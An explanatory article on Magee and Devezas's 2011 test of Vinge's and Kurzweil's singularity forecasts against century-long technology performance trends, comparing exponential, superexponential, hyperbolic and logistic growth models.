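# Magee and Devezas's 2011 test of singularity forecasts against technology trends

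## What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

In 2011 Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tessaleno Devezas published "How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?" in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs cannot continue as before. Magee and Devezas checked Vernor Vinge's and Ray Kurzweil's well-known forecasts of a singularity against long records of technical performance, and argued against an imminent one.

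The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technical change, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine by the end of the twentieth century.

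Later writers used the word "singularity" even more broadly. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings, including accelerating change in general, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, Good's intelligence explosion, and literally infinite progress. Vinge and Kurzweil both use the word, but they expect a singularity for different reasons, so different measurements are relevant to each forecast.

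### Vinge's cause

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) starts with technology producing a greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years. He thought this could happen by any of several routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain.

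Vinge argued that a greater-than-human intelligence would speed up invention. It could then invent a still greater intelligence, in less time than the previous step took. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected an intelligence that ran the same trials at much higher speed to leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals.

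The same premise implies that the future becomes unpredictable, because people can forecast a world whose main actors think roughly as they do but lose that ability when the main actors are far more intelligent. Vinge therefore considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, rapid progress would produce only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

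Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and "based largely on this trend" Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another minority suspected that hardware was as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

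Vinge became more wary of extrapolating trends but kept his forecast. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of software engineers not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and offered them scenarios in which hardware growth collapses, levels off or continues. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk five years later, Vinge (2010) kept the window of 2005 to 2030 and wrote that developments felt to him more like an avalanche than a trend. He meant that so many separate lines of research could lead to superhuman intelligence that the failure of one would matter little.

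### Kurzweil's trend

Kurzweil, an inventor, started forecasting because he wanted to time his products. He collected data on how fast information technologies improve and drew from them what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially and that the rate itself tends to rise. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argues that progress is exponential because each stage of evolution uses the products of the stage before, and that the rate rises because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money. His example is the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

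Any single technology eventually reaches a limit, as transistors must when they can shrink no further. Kurzweil argues that a new approach takes over when the old one slows, so that a series of S-shaped curves adds up to one long exponential. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described Moore's law, the steady shrinking of components on a chip, as the latest of five such approaches in computing. He estimated that a dollar bought a billion times more computation in 2009 than when he was a student at MIT, and he expected another billionfold gain within 25 years. Vinge (2005) described the same pattern at a conference that September, with overall hardware improvement lying on top of the curves of individual technologies.

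Kurzweil derived two dates from these trends. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In his questions and answers on the book, he set the date of the singularity at 2045.

The second date comes from a calculation that AI Impacts reconstructs step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all living brains together at 10²⁶. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so the hardware built each year would roughly match all of humanity. Kurzweil places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and one year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity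 of all human brains. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching all of humanity in a single year would not already be a profound disruption, or why a factor of a billion should mark the singularity.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 also depends on the claim that computing per dollar grows at a rising rate. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and his dates leave at most fifteen years for them, so computing per dollar would have to double every six months or faster. At the yearly doubling he reported for 2005, thirty doublings would take until the early 2060s.

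Kurzweil also includes Good's feedback loop, expecting machines to improve their own designs in a cycle that unaided humans cannot follow. He uses it to answer the objection that progress must slow down once it outruns human thought. In his account, machines take over the thinking and the old trend continues, whereas Vinge expects the same event to break the trend. This main difference between them is easy to miss because both describe self-improving machines and expect them within a few decades.

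### Four ways to grow

Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage per year. If X is the quantity and r the rate, then dX/dt = rX, which gives X(t) = X₀e^(rt). The doubling time is constant and equals ln 2 divided by r. A quantity that doubles every 20 years grows fourfold in 40 years and 32-fold in a century.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a limit K to exponential growth: dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K). While X is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As X nears K, the term approaches zero and growth stops. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve but denies that the succession of technologies does, so he and Modis disagree about whether the overall curve has a limit within reach.

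In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so doubling times shrink. If they shrink quickly enough, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, then 5, and so on, each taking half as long as the last. However many of these times one adds, the total stays below 40 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 40, when the quantity becomes infinite. This growth is hyperbolic, and the date is a finite-time singularity. In the example, X(t) = 40X₀/(40 − t), whose denominator reaches zero in year 40.

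If the doubling times instead shrink as 20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on (20 years, 10, 6.7, 5, 4), they still fall towards zero, but their sum has no upper bound, so the quantity stays finite at every date, though it soon becomes enormous. The table shows all four curves from a starting value of 1.

| Type of growth | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a limit of 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
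| Exponential, doubling every 20 years | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 32 |
| Superexponential, doubling times 20, 10, 6.7, 5 … | 2 | 4 | 13 | about 10²⁵ |
| Hyperbolic, doubling times 20, 10, 5, 2.5 … | 2 | 4 | infinite | – |

The last two rows follow from a general rule that X can reach infinity on a particular date only if its growth rate also goes to infinity on that date. This is because the logarithm of X at any date equals its starting value plus all the growth accumulated since. If the growth rate starts at 3 percent and rises by one point every year, the total up to any given year is finite, so X is finite too. The same holds if the rate grows exponentially.

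A percentage growth rate can rise over time if it depends on the level already reached. In dX/dt = kXᵃ, the percentage rate is kXᵃ⁻¹. When a equals 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. When a is above 1, each gain raises the rate, so the next gain comes sooner and X becomes infinite at a finite date. Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* claims that positive feedback produces exponentials and never singularities. That is true when growth is exactly proportional to X, but any fixed value of a above 1, however slightly, produces a singularity.

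Kurzweil works through this equation in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, and rejects it. In his own model, computing power is proportional to knowledge and new knowledge is proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He then multiplies the growth of knowledge by the resources that society devotes to computing, which he assumes also grow exponentially on their own. This produces a double exponential, whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It grows faster than an exponential but always stays finite. Kurzweil prefers it because it fits his data, in which the doubling time falls from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by 2005, and because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

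Sandberg finds the middle step odd because resources for computing presumably grow partly as a result of growing knowledge. If they do, Kurzweil's equations produce a finite-time singularity after all. A slight change in the growth rate can determine whether a model has a singularity. In Sandberg's survey, growth at the rate (1 + log X)X gives a double exponential, while growth at (1 + log²X)X reaches infinity at a finite date.

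Kurzweil writes that growth rates will be extreme but finite, and Vinge told his audiences in 2005 that nothing need become infinite at a singularity. Nagy and colleagues (2011), in *singularity as phase transition*, argue that influential writers in the field have dismissed finite-time singularities too readily. An exponential curve has no special date. Kurzweil speaks of the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. Only a hyperbolic curve determines a date, which is when it becomes infinite. Forecasters who use other curves have to choose a threshold separately, as Kurzweil does with his factor of a billion.

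### Which data could count

Kurzweil's forecast can be tested fairly directly with long series of functional performance metrics, which measure how well a function is carried out per unit of some input, whatever device does it. One such metric, calculations per second per dollar, runs unbroken from mechanical calculators to microchips. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth makes a straight line, a double exponential bends upward and a logistic curve flattens out. A straight line would support the law of accelerating returns in its claim that growth is exponential, but count against its claim that the growth rate itself rises, on which the 2045 date depends. A flattening that no new technology reversed would count against both claims.

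A finite-time singularity would look different in the data. In the example above, 1/X falls in a straight line to zero in year 40, so a plot of 1/X against time should reveal the date in advance. But short or noisy records cannot separate these curves. The superexponential and hyperbolic rows of the table agree exactly for the first 30 years, and over the first 20 the logistic row is only a tenth below the exponential one.

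Vinge's forecast is much harder to test with such data, since it concerns the effects of something that did not yet exist when people compiled the records. Sandberg summarises a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that treats machines as extra members of the computer science community and shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar as that community grows. Until machines come close to human ability, they add almost nothing, and computing power per dollar doubles every four years. After that milestone, the model reaches infinity in under five years with heavy spending on AI, and in about 21 years with a hundredth as much. Growth before the milestone would look like an ordinary exponential, so Sandberg concludes that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

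Technology trends can still bear on whether greater-than-human intelligence is coming. Vinge said that if his prediction failed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for the next generation of hardware. Machines would become very powerful, but none would ever "wake up." The latest date he gave, 2030, has not yet passed.

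## How Magee and Devezas tested the claims

Magee and Devezas both trained in materials science and later turned to studying technical change. Magee earned a doctorate in metallurgy in 1966 and worked at Ford for 35 years, first as a researcher and later as a director of vehicle engineering. He then became a professor of the practice at MIT where, according to MIT's *Biographic Information*, he studies how to predict when one technology will overtake another and when technical change will depart from past trends. Devezas earned a first degree in physics in Rio de Janeiro and a doctorate in materials engineering in Germany. According to Escavador's *Tessaleno Campos Devezas*, he taught innovation theory, technological forecasting and materials engineering at the University of Beira Interior in Portugal. He is best known for his work on Kondratieff waves, supposed cycles of about half a century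 in economic growth.

Their 2011 paper joined an existing debate about Kurzweil's singularity. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* lists it among discussions of the subject, with papers by Ayres (2006), Modis (2006) and Linstone (2014). The paper is also part of a longer series of measurement studies. MIT's *Publications*, a list of Magee's work, includes it after two studies of information and energy technology and before several studies of other fields. These other studies explain the method, the data and the case for constant growth rates in detail, and their results can be compared directly with Kurzweil's forecast.

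### From devices to a growth rate

The method tracks technology by function, because functions outlast the devices that perform them, so a data series built on a function can run for a century or more. Magee and his co-author Heebyung Koh applied three operations (storing, transporting and transforming) to information and to energy, which gives six categories. For example, a computer transforms information, a cable transports it, and a battery stores energy.

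The next step is to choose a functional performance metric. In the Santa Fe Institute talk *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) distinguished simple figures of merit, such as the speed of a transistor, from metrics that divide an output by an input. Dividing by an input matters because anyone can get more output by spending more. Two identical computers do twice as many calculations as one but also cost twice as much, so calculations per second per dollar stay the same until the technology itself improves.

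The input can also be volume or weight. Magee and Devezas (2016) give as examples megabits stored per cubic centimetre and watt-hours stored per kilogram in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*. Benson and Magee (2015) say in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that a good metric includes whatever affects a buyer's decision. For solar panels, that metric is watts per dollar.

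Successive devices then go into a single series. The computation series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the storage series from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks. Koh and Magee fitted their trends only to devices that no earlier device had outperformed, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues explain in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). Researchers therefore don't have to track every product on the market. It also means the series can never fall, and a period without progress appears as a gap between points.

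The last step is to take the logarithm of the metric and fit a straight line, log y = α + βt + ε, where t is time and ε is random noise. The slope β is the improvement rate, which Benson and Magee call k. This is a continuous rate, so the gain over one year is eᵏ − 1. The two are almost equal for slow technologies, where a k of 0.04 means 4.1 percent a year. But a k of 0.35 means 42 percent a year, which over 40 years multiplies the metric by 1.2 million, compared with 163,000 for an annual gain of exactly 35 percent.

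Small differences in the rate add up to very large differences in performance. The table treats each rate as a yearly percentage gain.

| Improvement rate | Example | Doubling time | Gain over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Slowest energy technologies | 23 years | 3.3-fold |
| 4% | Turbines | 18 years | 4.8-fold |
| 13% | Fastest energy technologies | 5.7 years | 130-fold |
| 19% | Slowest information technologies | 4 years | 1,050-fold |
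| 35% | Computer chips | 2.3 years | 163,000-fold |
| 37% | Fastest information technologies | 2.2 years | 294,000-fold |

### A century of records

Nagy and colleagues drew six data series from Koh and Magee's 2006 study of information technology. Three measure bandwidth, calculations per second, and information stored per unit of volume, and the other three take cost into account. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee found improvement rates of 19 to 37 percent a year, which varied fairly little within each category.

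Two years later, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee applied the same three operations to energy, again with records covering more than 100 years. Energy technology also improved roughly exponentially, but only by 3 to 13 percent a year. The rates varied much more within each category, especially between different types of energy. The data were harder to recover and the metrics harder to define, so there is no single rate for energy as there roughly is for computation.

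Neither study found sudden jumps in capability, even where one technology had largely displaced another, and neither found clear signs of levelling off. The transistor was a radical departure from the vacuum tube, yet on a logarithmic graph of computing performance it continues the earlier trend. This supports Kurzweil's view that a succession of limited technologies can add up to one long exponential, and counts against the idea that a sufficiently novel device normally shifts the trend. The evidence against short interruptions is weaker, because the early records are sparse and a jump followed by a pause could easily fall between two data points.

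### Why information technology improves faster

Koh and Magee attribute the difference in rates to the physics of the two fields. Energy technologies face losses and limits on efficiency, which tie the parts of a machine closely together. Information technologies carry very little power, so engineers can more easily build them from modules, a point Koh and Magee take from Daniel Whitney. Separate teams can improve modules at the same time, but they must develop closely tied parts together because a change to one forces changes to the others.

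In his Santa Fe talk, Magee described two ways modularity could speed up progress. Engineers can generate more ideas, because they can work on each component independently. They can also evaluate ideas faster, because fewer ideas require testing the whole system.

Magee added a second factor, the effect of size. Some technologies become more cost-effective as they grow, but practical limits on size rule out gains as large as a trillionfold. To illustrate this, he asked his audience to imagine a wind turbine a thousand kilometres high. Technologies that improve by shrinking can have much more room to improve. He thought the effect of size influences how far a technology can improve, but not necessarily how fast.

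Magee considered several other explanations and found them weak, including spending on research. He compared three industries that spent similar amounts in 1965.

| Industry | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Pharmaceutical drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | under 1% |

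Drug companies increased their spending the most and improved their products the least by this measure. Magee concluded that higher spending is mostly an effect of progress, because better products bring in more revenue and companies put part of it into research. He doubted that adding researchers would much shorten the time it takes to learn from each attempt.

This conflicts with Kurzweil's claim that growing investment raises the growth rate. Chip makers increased their research spending more than 200-fold, yet Magee still describes their progress with a single rate. But three industries are a small sample, and comparing them cannot show how fast chips would have improved on a fixed budget. The extra money may have achieved little, or the industry may have needed all of it to keep the rate from falling.

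The modularity explanation was untested in 2008. Magee said researchers lacked an objective way to measure how far a technology can be divided into parts. He and other colleagues continued this work, but *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) still describes the influence of size and of interactions between components as a conjecture.

### The case for a constant rate

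Magee's Santa Fe talk centred on why Gordon Moore had been so "lucky". In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted exponential growth in the number of components on a chip, and the industry followed the prediction for decades. A popular explanation is that the prediction fulfilled itself, because chip makers agreed on shared roadmaps and worked to meet them. If so, the steady trend would reflect coordination in one industry and would be weak evidence about technology in general.

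Magee answered that more than 40 long series show exponential progress, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and that Moore's was the only one anyone had predicted. Computation had also improved by seven orders of magnitude before Moore wrote. Moore could recognise the trend because his field improved tenfold in about three and a half years. An engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about 40 years to see as much change. Magee also asked whether a 1965 forecast that batteries would improve by 35 percent a year would have produced a car battery that has a 300-mile range and fits in the hand.

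A second alternative links progress to production instead of time. In the chip data Magee showed, the price falls by about 35 percent with each doubling of the total number of units ever made, and this curve fits the data almost perfectly. But if total production grows exponentially, a steady fall per doubling is also a steady fall per year, so a good fit cannot show which variable matters. The choice matters for forecasting because a surge in production would speed up progress if progress depends on production, but not if it depends on time. Magee considered time the more fundamental variable, and he and Devezas later cited a broader study by his group in support.

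The third alternative was a logistic curve. Fitted to Moore's original data, it levels off below 10⁴, but by 2008 the industry had reached about 10⁹, at least 100,000 times that ceiling. With such early data, small irregularities in the last few points largely determine where the fitted ceiling falls. This failure is a reason to distrust forecasts of limits from early data, such as those Modis favours, but it does not show that chips have no limit. Magee left that question open, saying only that limits had not appeared in any functional performance metric "(yet?)".

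In Magee's own model, engineers build on accumulated knowledge, so capability grows each year in proportion to the level already reached, which produces an exponential. He thought the irregularity of invention might explain why the trend is regular. Individual inventions depend on chance, rule-breaking and ideas from other fields, and he doubted that anyone could predict them, but the combined effect of many inventions can still be steady.

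Magee assumes exact proportionality, but slightly stronger feedback could produce a finite-time singularity instead. The support for a constant rate therefore comes from the measured trends, not the model.

In a later paper, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Basnet and Magee cite exponential trends in 73 metrics across 28 fields. Magee and Devezas put the rates at 3 to 65 percent a year. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, large studies agree that performance follows a random walk around an exponential. In a random walk, a good or bad year shifts the level from which all later years start, so forecast errors accumulate. Even if the underlying rate is constant, a forecast for 40 years ahead is much less certain than one for five.

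Magee also used constant rates to make his own forecasts. In 2008 he suggested that solar panels would be better than oil for generating electricity in many applications by about 2020, and that capacitors would be better than batteries in many applications by about 2015 and in almost all within about 30 years. The solar forecast has held up well. Batteries still power nearly all phones and electric cars, although the longer capacitor forecast runs until about 2038.

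### What constant rates imply for the forecasts

A constant growth rate would undermine Kurzweil's date for the singularity. He needs computing per dollar to rise by a factor of a billion between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At 37 percent a year, the fastest rate that Koh and Magee found for information technology, that rise would take 66 years and end in the late 2090s. At 19 percent, it would take about 119 years. Both estimates favor Kurzweil because they accept his starting level for the early 2030s, which he also derived from a rising growth rate.

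These figures support the conclusion that a singularity of Kurzweil's kind is not imminent. They do not rule out a later one, since exponential growth eventually passes any finite threshold. They also depend on Kurzweil's threshold, which is arbitrary. If a thousandfold gain in computing were enough to transform human affairs, growth of 37 percent a year would produce it in 22 years.

The different rates of improvement between fields are a separate argument against a general break. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, half for computing that improves by 35 percent a year and half for an energy component that improves by 4 percent. After 20 years, a machine of the same performance costs about $229, of which computing accounts for little more than $1. From then on, the price falls by roughly 4 percent a year, however fast computing improves. After 40 years, the whole machine is less than ten times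 cheaper, even though computing is 163,000 times cheaper.

This argument applies to products that need both components and cannot replace one with the other. It is weaker for software and scientific research, where cheaper computing can sometimes replace physical equipment. Kurzweil's calculation concerns computing alone, so slow progress in turbines does not affect his date, but it does make the rest of the physical economy less likely to change as fast as computing.

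Functional performance metrics also leave out how people use a technology. Magee acknowledged this in Santa Fe, where he quoted the technology researcher Arnulf Grübler's view that an invention changes the world only once it spreads. In their later paper, Magee and Devezas examined one effect of use by asking whether technical progress reduces the total amount of material people consume. Better technology needs less material for the same job, but it also makes the job cheaper, so people want more of it.

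Their model compares these two effects using the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which consumption rises when income rises by 1 percent or the effective price falls by 1 percent. If population grows by 1 percent a year and income per person by 2 percent, total material use for a technology that improves by 4 percent a year falls only if the elasticity is below 0.5. For a technology that improves by 35 percent a year, it falls if the elasticity is below about 0.92. Magee and Devezas found no fall consistent with the model in any of the 57 cases they studied, including cases from information technology. A metric can therefore improve very rapidly while consumption rises in an ordinary way, and the metric alone is not enough to show how much society will change.

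These results have little bearing on Vinge's forecast. The argument against Kurzweil depends on whether the growth rates are constant. Koh and Magee estimated each rate by fitting a straight line, which gives a single average rate even when the true rate is rising. Nagy and colleagues fitted more flexible curves to the same information technology data and rejected a constant rate in all six series.

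## Whether technical progress is itself speeding up

Nagy and colleagues published their study in the same issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* as Magee and Devezas. They used Koh and Magee's records, with Magee's help, yet concluded that information technology improves at a rising rate. Magee, Basnet and colleagues later extended the case for constant rates to 28 fields in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016). The physicist Theodore Modis holds that change has already reached its fastest pace, and his *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) compares that view with the record of the past twenty years.

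| Pace of progress | Study | Data | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Nagy and colleagues | Koh and Magee's six information technology metrics | Hyperbola, double exponential, or two exponentials in succession |
| Constant | Magee and colleagues | Technical performance in 28 fields | Exponential |
| Falling | Modis | 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet | Logistic |

### Shrinking doubling times

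Koh and Magee's straight-line fits assume that the growth rate is fixed and that each observation's error is independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues examined the errors and found that neither assumption held. They therefore allowed observations close together in time to have similar errors, and replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε

The number λ sets the shape of the growth curve. If λ is zero, the curve is an ordinary exponential, and if λ is positive, it grows more slowly than an exponential. If λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero at a finite date. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would shrink by about 0.07 years per year, so a technology that now doubles every two years would reach its singularity in about 29 years. These curves solve the equation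 dX/dt = kXᵃ with a = 1 − λ.

In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant. Each fit also implies a date for a finite-time singularity, but Nagy and colleagues considered the dates much too uncertain to be meaningful.

They then tried two other accelerating curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-part exponential, whose growth rate changes once and is otherwise constant. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-part exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank these three curves, but the single exponential clearly failed.

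Much of Magee and Devezas's argument still holds if the two-part exponential is correct. In that case, the growth rate rose once and has been constant since, so recent progress is exponential and lacks the continuing acceleration that Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires. If either of the other two curves is correct, a century-long average understates the current rate, and waiting times calculated from that average are too long.

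Other researchers had already found single breaks of this kind. The economist William Nordhaus reported a major one in computing speed around the Second World War, and Magee and Amaya interpreted the history of wireless transmission as a series with abrupt shifts. Nagy and colleagues were wary of forecasting with the two-part curve, because if a model allows one change of trend, there is no reason to rule out another.

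Nagy and colleagues also proposed a mechanism in which an innovation has many requirements and arrives only when engineers have met the last of them. The statistics of these "last arrivals" lead to the same formula for y, with λ negative, zero or positive depending on how the arrival times are distributed. The mechanism therefore allows acceleration but does not predict it, so the case for acceleration depends on the fits. The researchers had already seen the data they fitted, and they acknowledged that such fits are an unreliable guide to the future.

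Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, treat the date at which a hyperbolic trend would become infinite as a deadline by which the trend must break. Their example is a 1960 study by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2011 the hyperbolic trend was already breaking down, mostly because fertility was falling. The fit had described the past very well and correctly implied that the trend could not last, but it did not show how or when the trend would end.

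### Straight lines in 28 fields

Magee and colleagues plotted the logarithm of performance against time in each of their 28 fields and measured the fit by r², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which exceeded 0.7 in every field. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) added two fields and published the underlying numbers. Annual improvement rates, compounded continuously, range from 0.012 for the yield of hybrid corn (a doubling time of 58 years) to 0.651 for optical telecommunications (about 13 months). The r² values range from 0.73 for superconductors to 0.99 for camera sensors and fuel cells.

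These are good fits, but r² is a weak test of whether a rate is constant. If a technology's growth rate rose steadily from 10 to 30 percent a year over 50 years, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced, noise-free data would still have an r² of 0.98. Most of the 30 series have a lower r². Ten of them also have fewer than ten observations, too few to show a gradual curve.

The choice of period also matters. Triulzi and Magee estimated rates only from record-breaking devices and, where a series was long enough, only from those after 1976, to match their patent data. A rate that rises slowly over a century can look constant over thirty years, as would one that rose only once, for instance in the 1940s. The straight lines since 1976 are therefore compatible with the century-long curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted. Magee and colleagues wrote that the exponential is imperfect even where r²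 exceeds 0.9, and recommended treating it as a foundation for more complex, nearly exponential relationships.

Magee and Devezas's stronger evidence concerns what drives progress. An equation named after Devendra Sahal relates improvement over time to growth in effort. If performance is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power w, and cumulative effort grows at a continuous rate g, then performance grows exponentially at the rate wg. For example, if w is 1.5 and cumulative effort grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, performance grows at 30 percent a year. Earlier researchers had measured effort by cumulative production, and Magee and colleagues also tried patents and revenue.

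The equation worked when effort grew exponentially. In nine fields, however, performance was only loosely related to the number of patents (r² below 0.5), though it still grew exponentially over time. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in a working paper with the same title, found that the equation gave poor estimates where performance grew exponentially but patenting did not. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that growing investment accelerates progress, since progress in those fields kept its pace without a matching growth in inventive output. But patents are an imperfect measure of effort because companies keep some inventions secret, as Benson and Magee acknowledge in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*.

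The coverage is also uneven. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count more than 30 fields with reliable measurements, which together account for less than 15 percent of US patents. In software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods. The gap in software is a serious problem for any forecast about machine intelligence.

### Recent computing

Data from after Koh and Magee's study show that some parts of computing slowed while computing as a whole kept improving. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Rieber and a co-author extended Koh and Magee's series for computation per dollar and found that it was still exponential. Processor clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Chip makers responded by putting several processors on one chip, and the number of transistors per chip continued to rise.

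Growth in memory chip capacity slowed in stages. For about twenty years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years, a gain of 59 percent a year. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, or 41 percent a year, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or 19 percent a year. Hard drive prices had been falling for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

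Such interruptions are common in individual technologies. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, finds that many have periods of both progress and stagnation, and that several series flatten during the Second World War, when research priorities changed. A change of pace in one component is therefore poor evidence that a whole function has reached its limit or that progress in general is accelerating.

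A 2023 forum post, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, defends Kurzweil's accelerating curve against analyses that find computation per dollar doubling every two to three years. Its author argues that short, recent periods capture only one type of hardware, and that the trend since 1900 implies a doubling time of about 0.93 years in 2023. That trend would produce a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, instead of a tenfold one. In the comments, the author explains that the formula was fitted by eye to Kurzweil's curve. The post is much weaker evidence than the statistical tests by Nagy and colleagues.

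The prices in the post allow a rough check of Kurzweil's timetable. In 2023 a thousand dollars bought about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second on a consumer graphics card. Kurzweil expected 1,250 times as many, 10¹⁷, in the early 2030s. At a doubling time of two to three years, computing would reach that level between about 2044 and 2054. The result depends on what counts as a calculation. One commenter points to a card whose specialised circuits perform low-precision arithmetic about five times more cheaply. Starting from that figure would bring the dates forward by five to seven years, still well after the early 2030s.

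### Milestones and the case for a peak

Modis measures change itself instead of technical performance. He compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources. They include the origin of life, the invention of agriculture, the industrial revolution and the internet. He assumed that all are equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone adds twice as much complexity if the next one follows in half the time. Kurzweil used the same milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of acceleration.

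Modis fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to the figures, using each milestone's number instead of its date. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic predicted the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis sees no event since the 1990s that compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concludes that the exponential has failed and that the pace of change is at its peak.

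Modis supports this with an analogy from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder rises throughout, but complexity is greatest halfway, because both the separate layers and the finished mixture are easy to describe. He expects the complexity of the human world to rise and fall in the same way. But the analogy holds for closed systems, and he describes the world of his milestones as open.

The failed prediction is less damaging to Kurzweil than it appears. In Modis's exponential fit, each interval between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before. Such intervals add up to a finite time, so the curve predicts infinitely many milestones by about 2021. Plotted against calendar time, it is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil rejected that kind of growth and placed his own singularity in 2045.

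Modis also grouped events in a way that makes the test hard to pass. He combined the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik into one milestone dated 1950. A list that merges nearly two decades of events could hardly show five separate milestones between 2009 and 2021. He suggests that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and a human mission to Mars, could form a single milestone in 2033. A forecaster who counted them separately could find the acceleration that Modis misses.

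Modis also answers the objection that cosmic events do not belong on the same list of milestones as inventions. He reports that removing the first two milestones barely changes the curves, and that removing everything before humans makes no significant difference. The early milestones therefore have little influence, and the result depends on the latest ones. The data follow an exponential until the fall of Rome, and the two curves differ noticeably only at the last point. There the exponential implies about 29 years between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, compared with the 45 years in Modis's list. Dating the last milestone to the arrival of the personal computer would remove most of the difference.

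Andrey Korotayev reanalysed the event series in Kurzweil's book and fitted the pace of events against calendar time. He found a close fit to a hyperbola with a singularity in 2029, which he interprets as the point where acceleration ends and the pace of change starts to fall. The pattern is visible in Modis's list, where each interval between events since the fall of Rome has taken up between 39 and 61 percent of the time then remaining until 2029.

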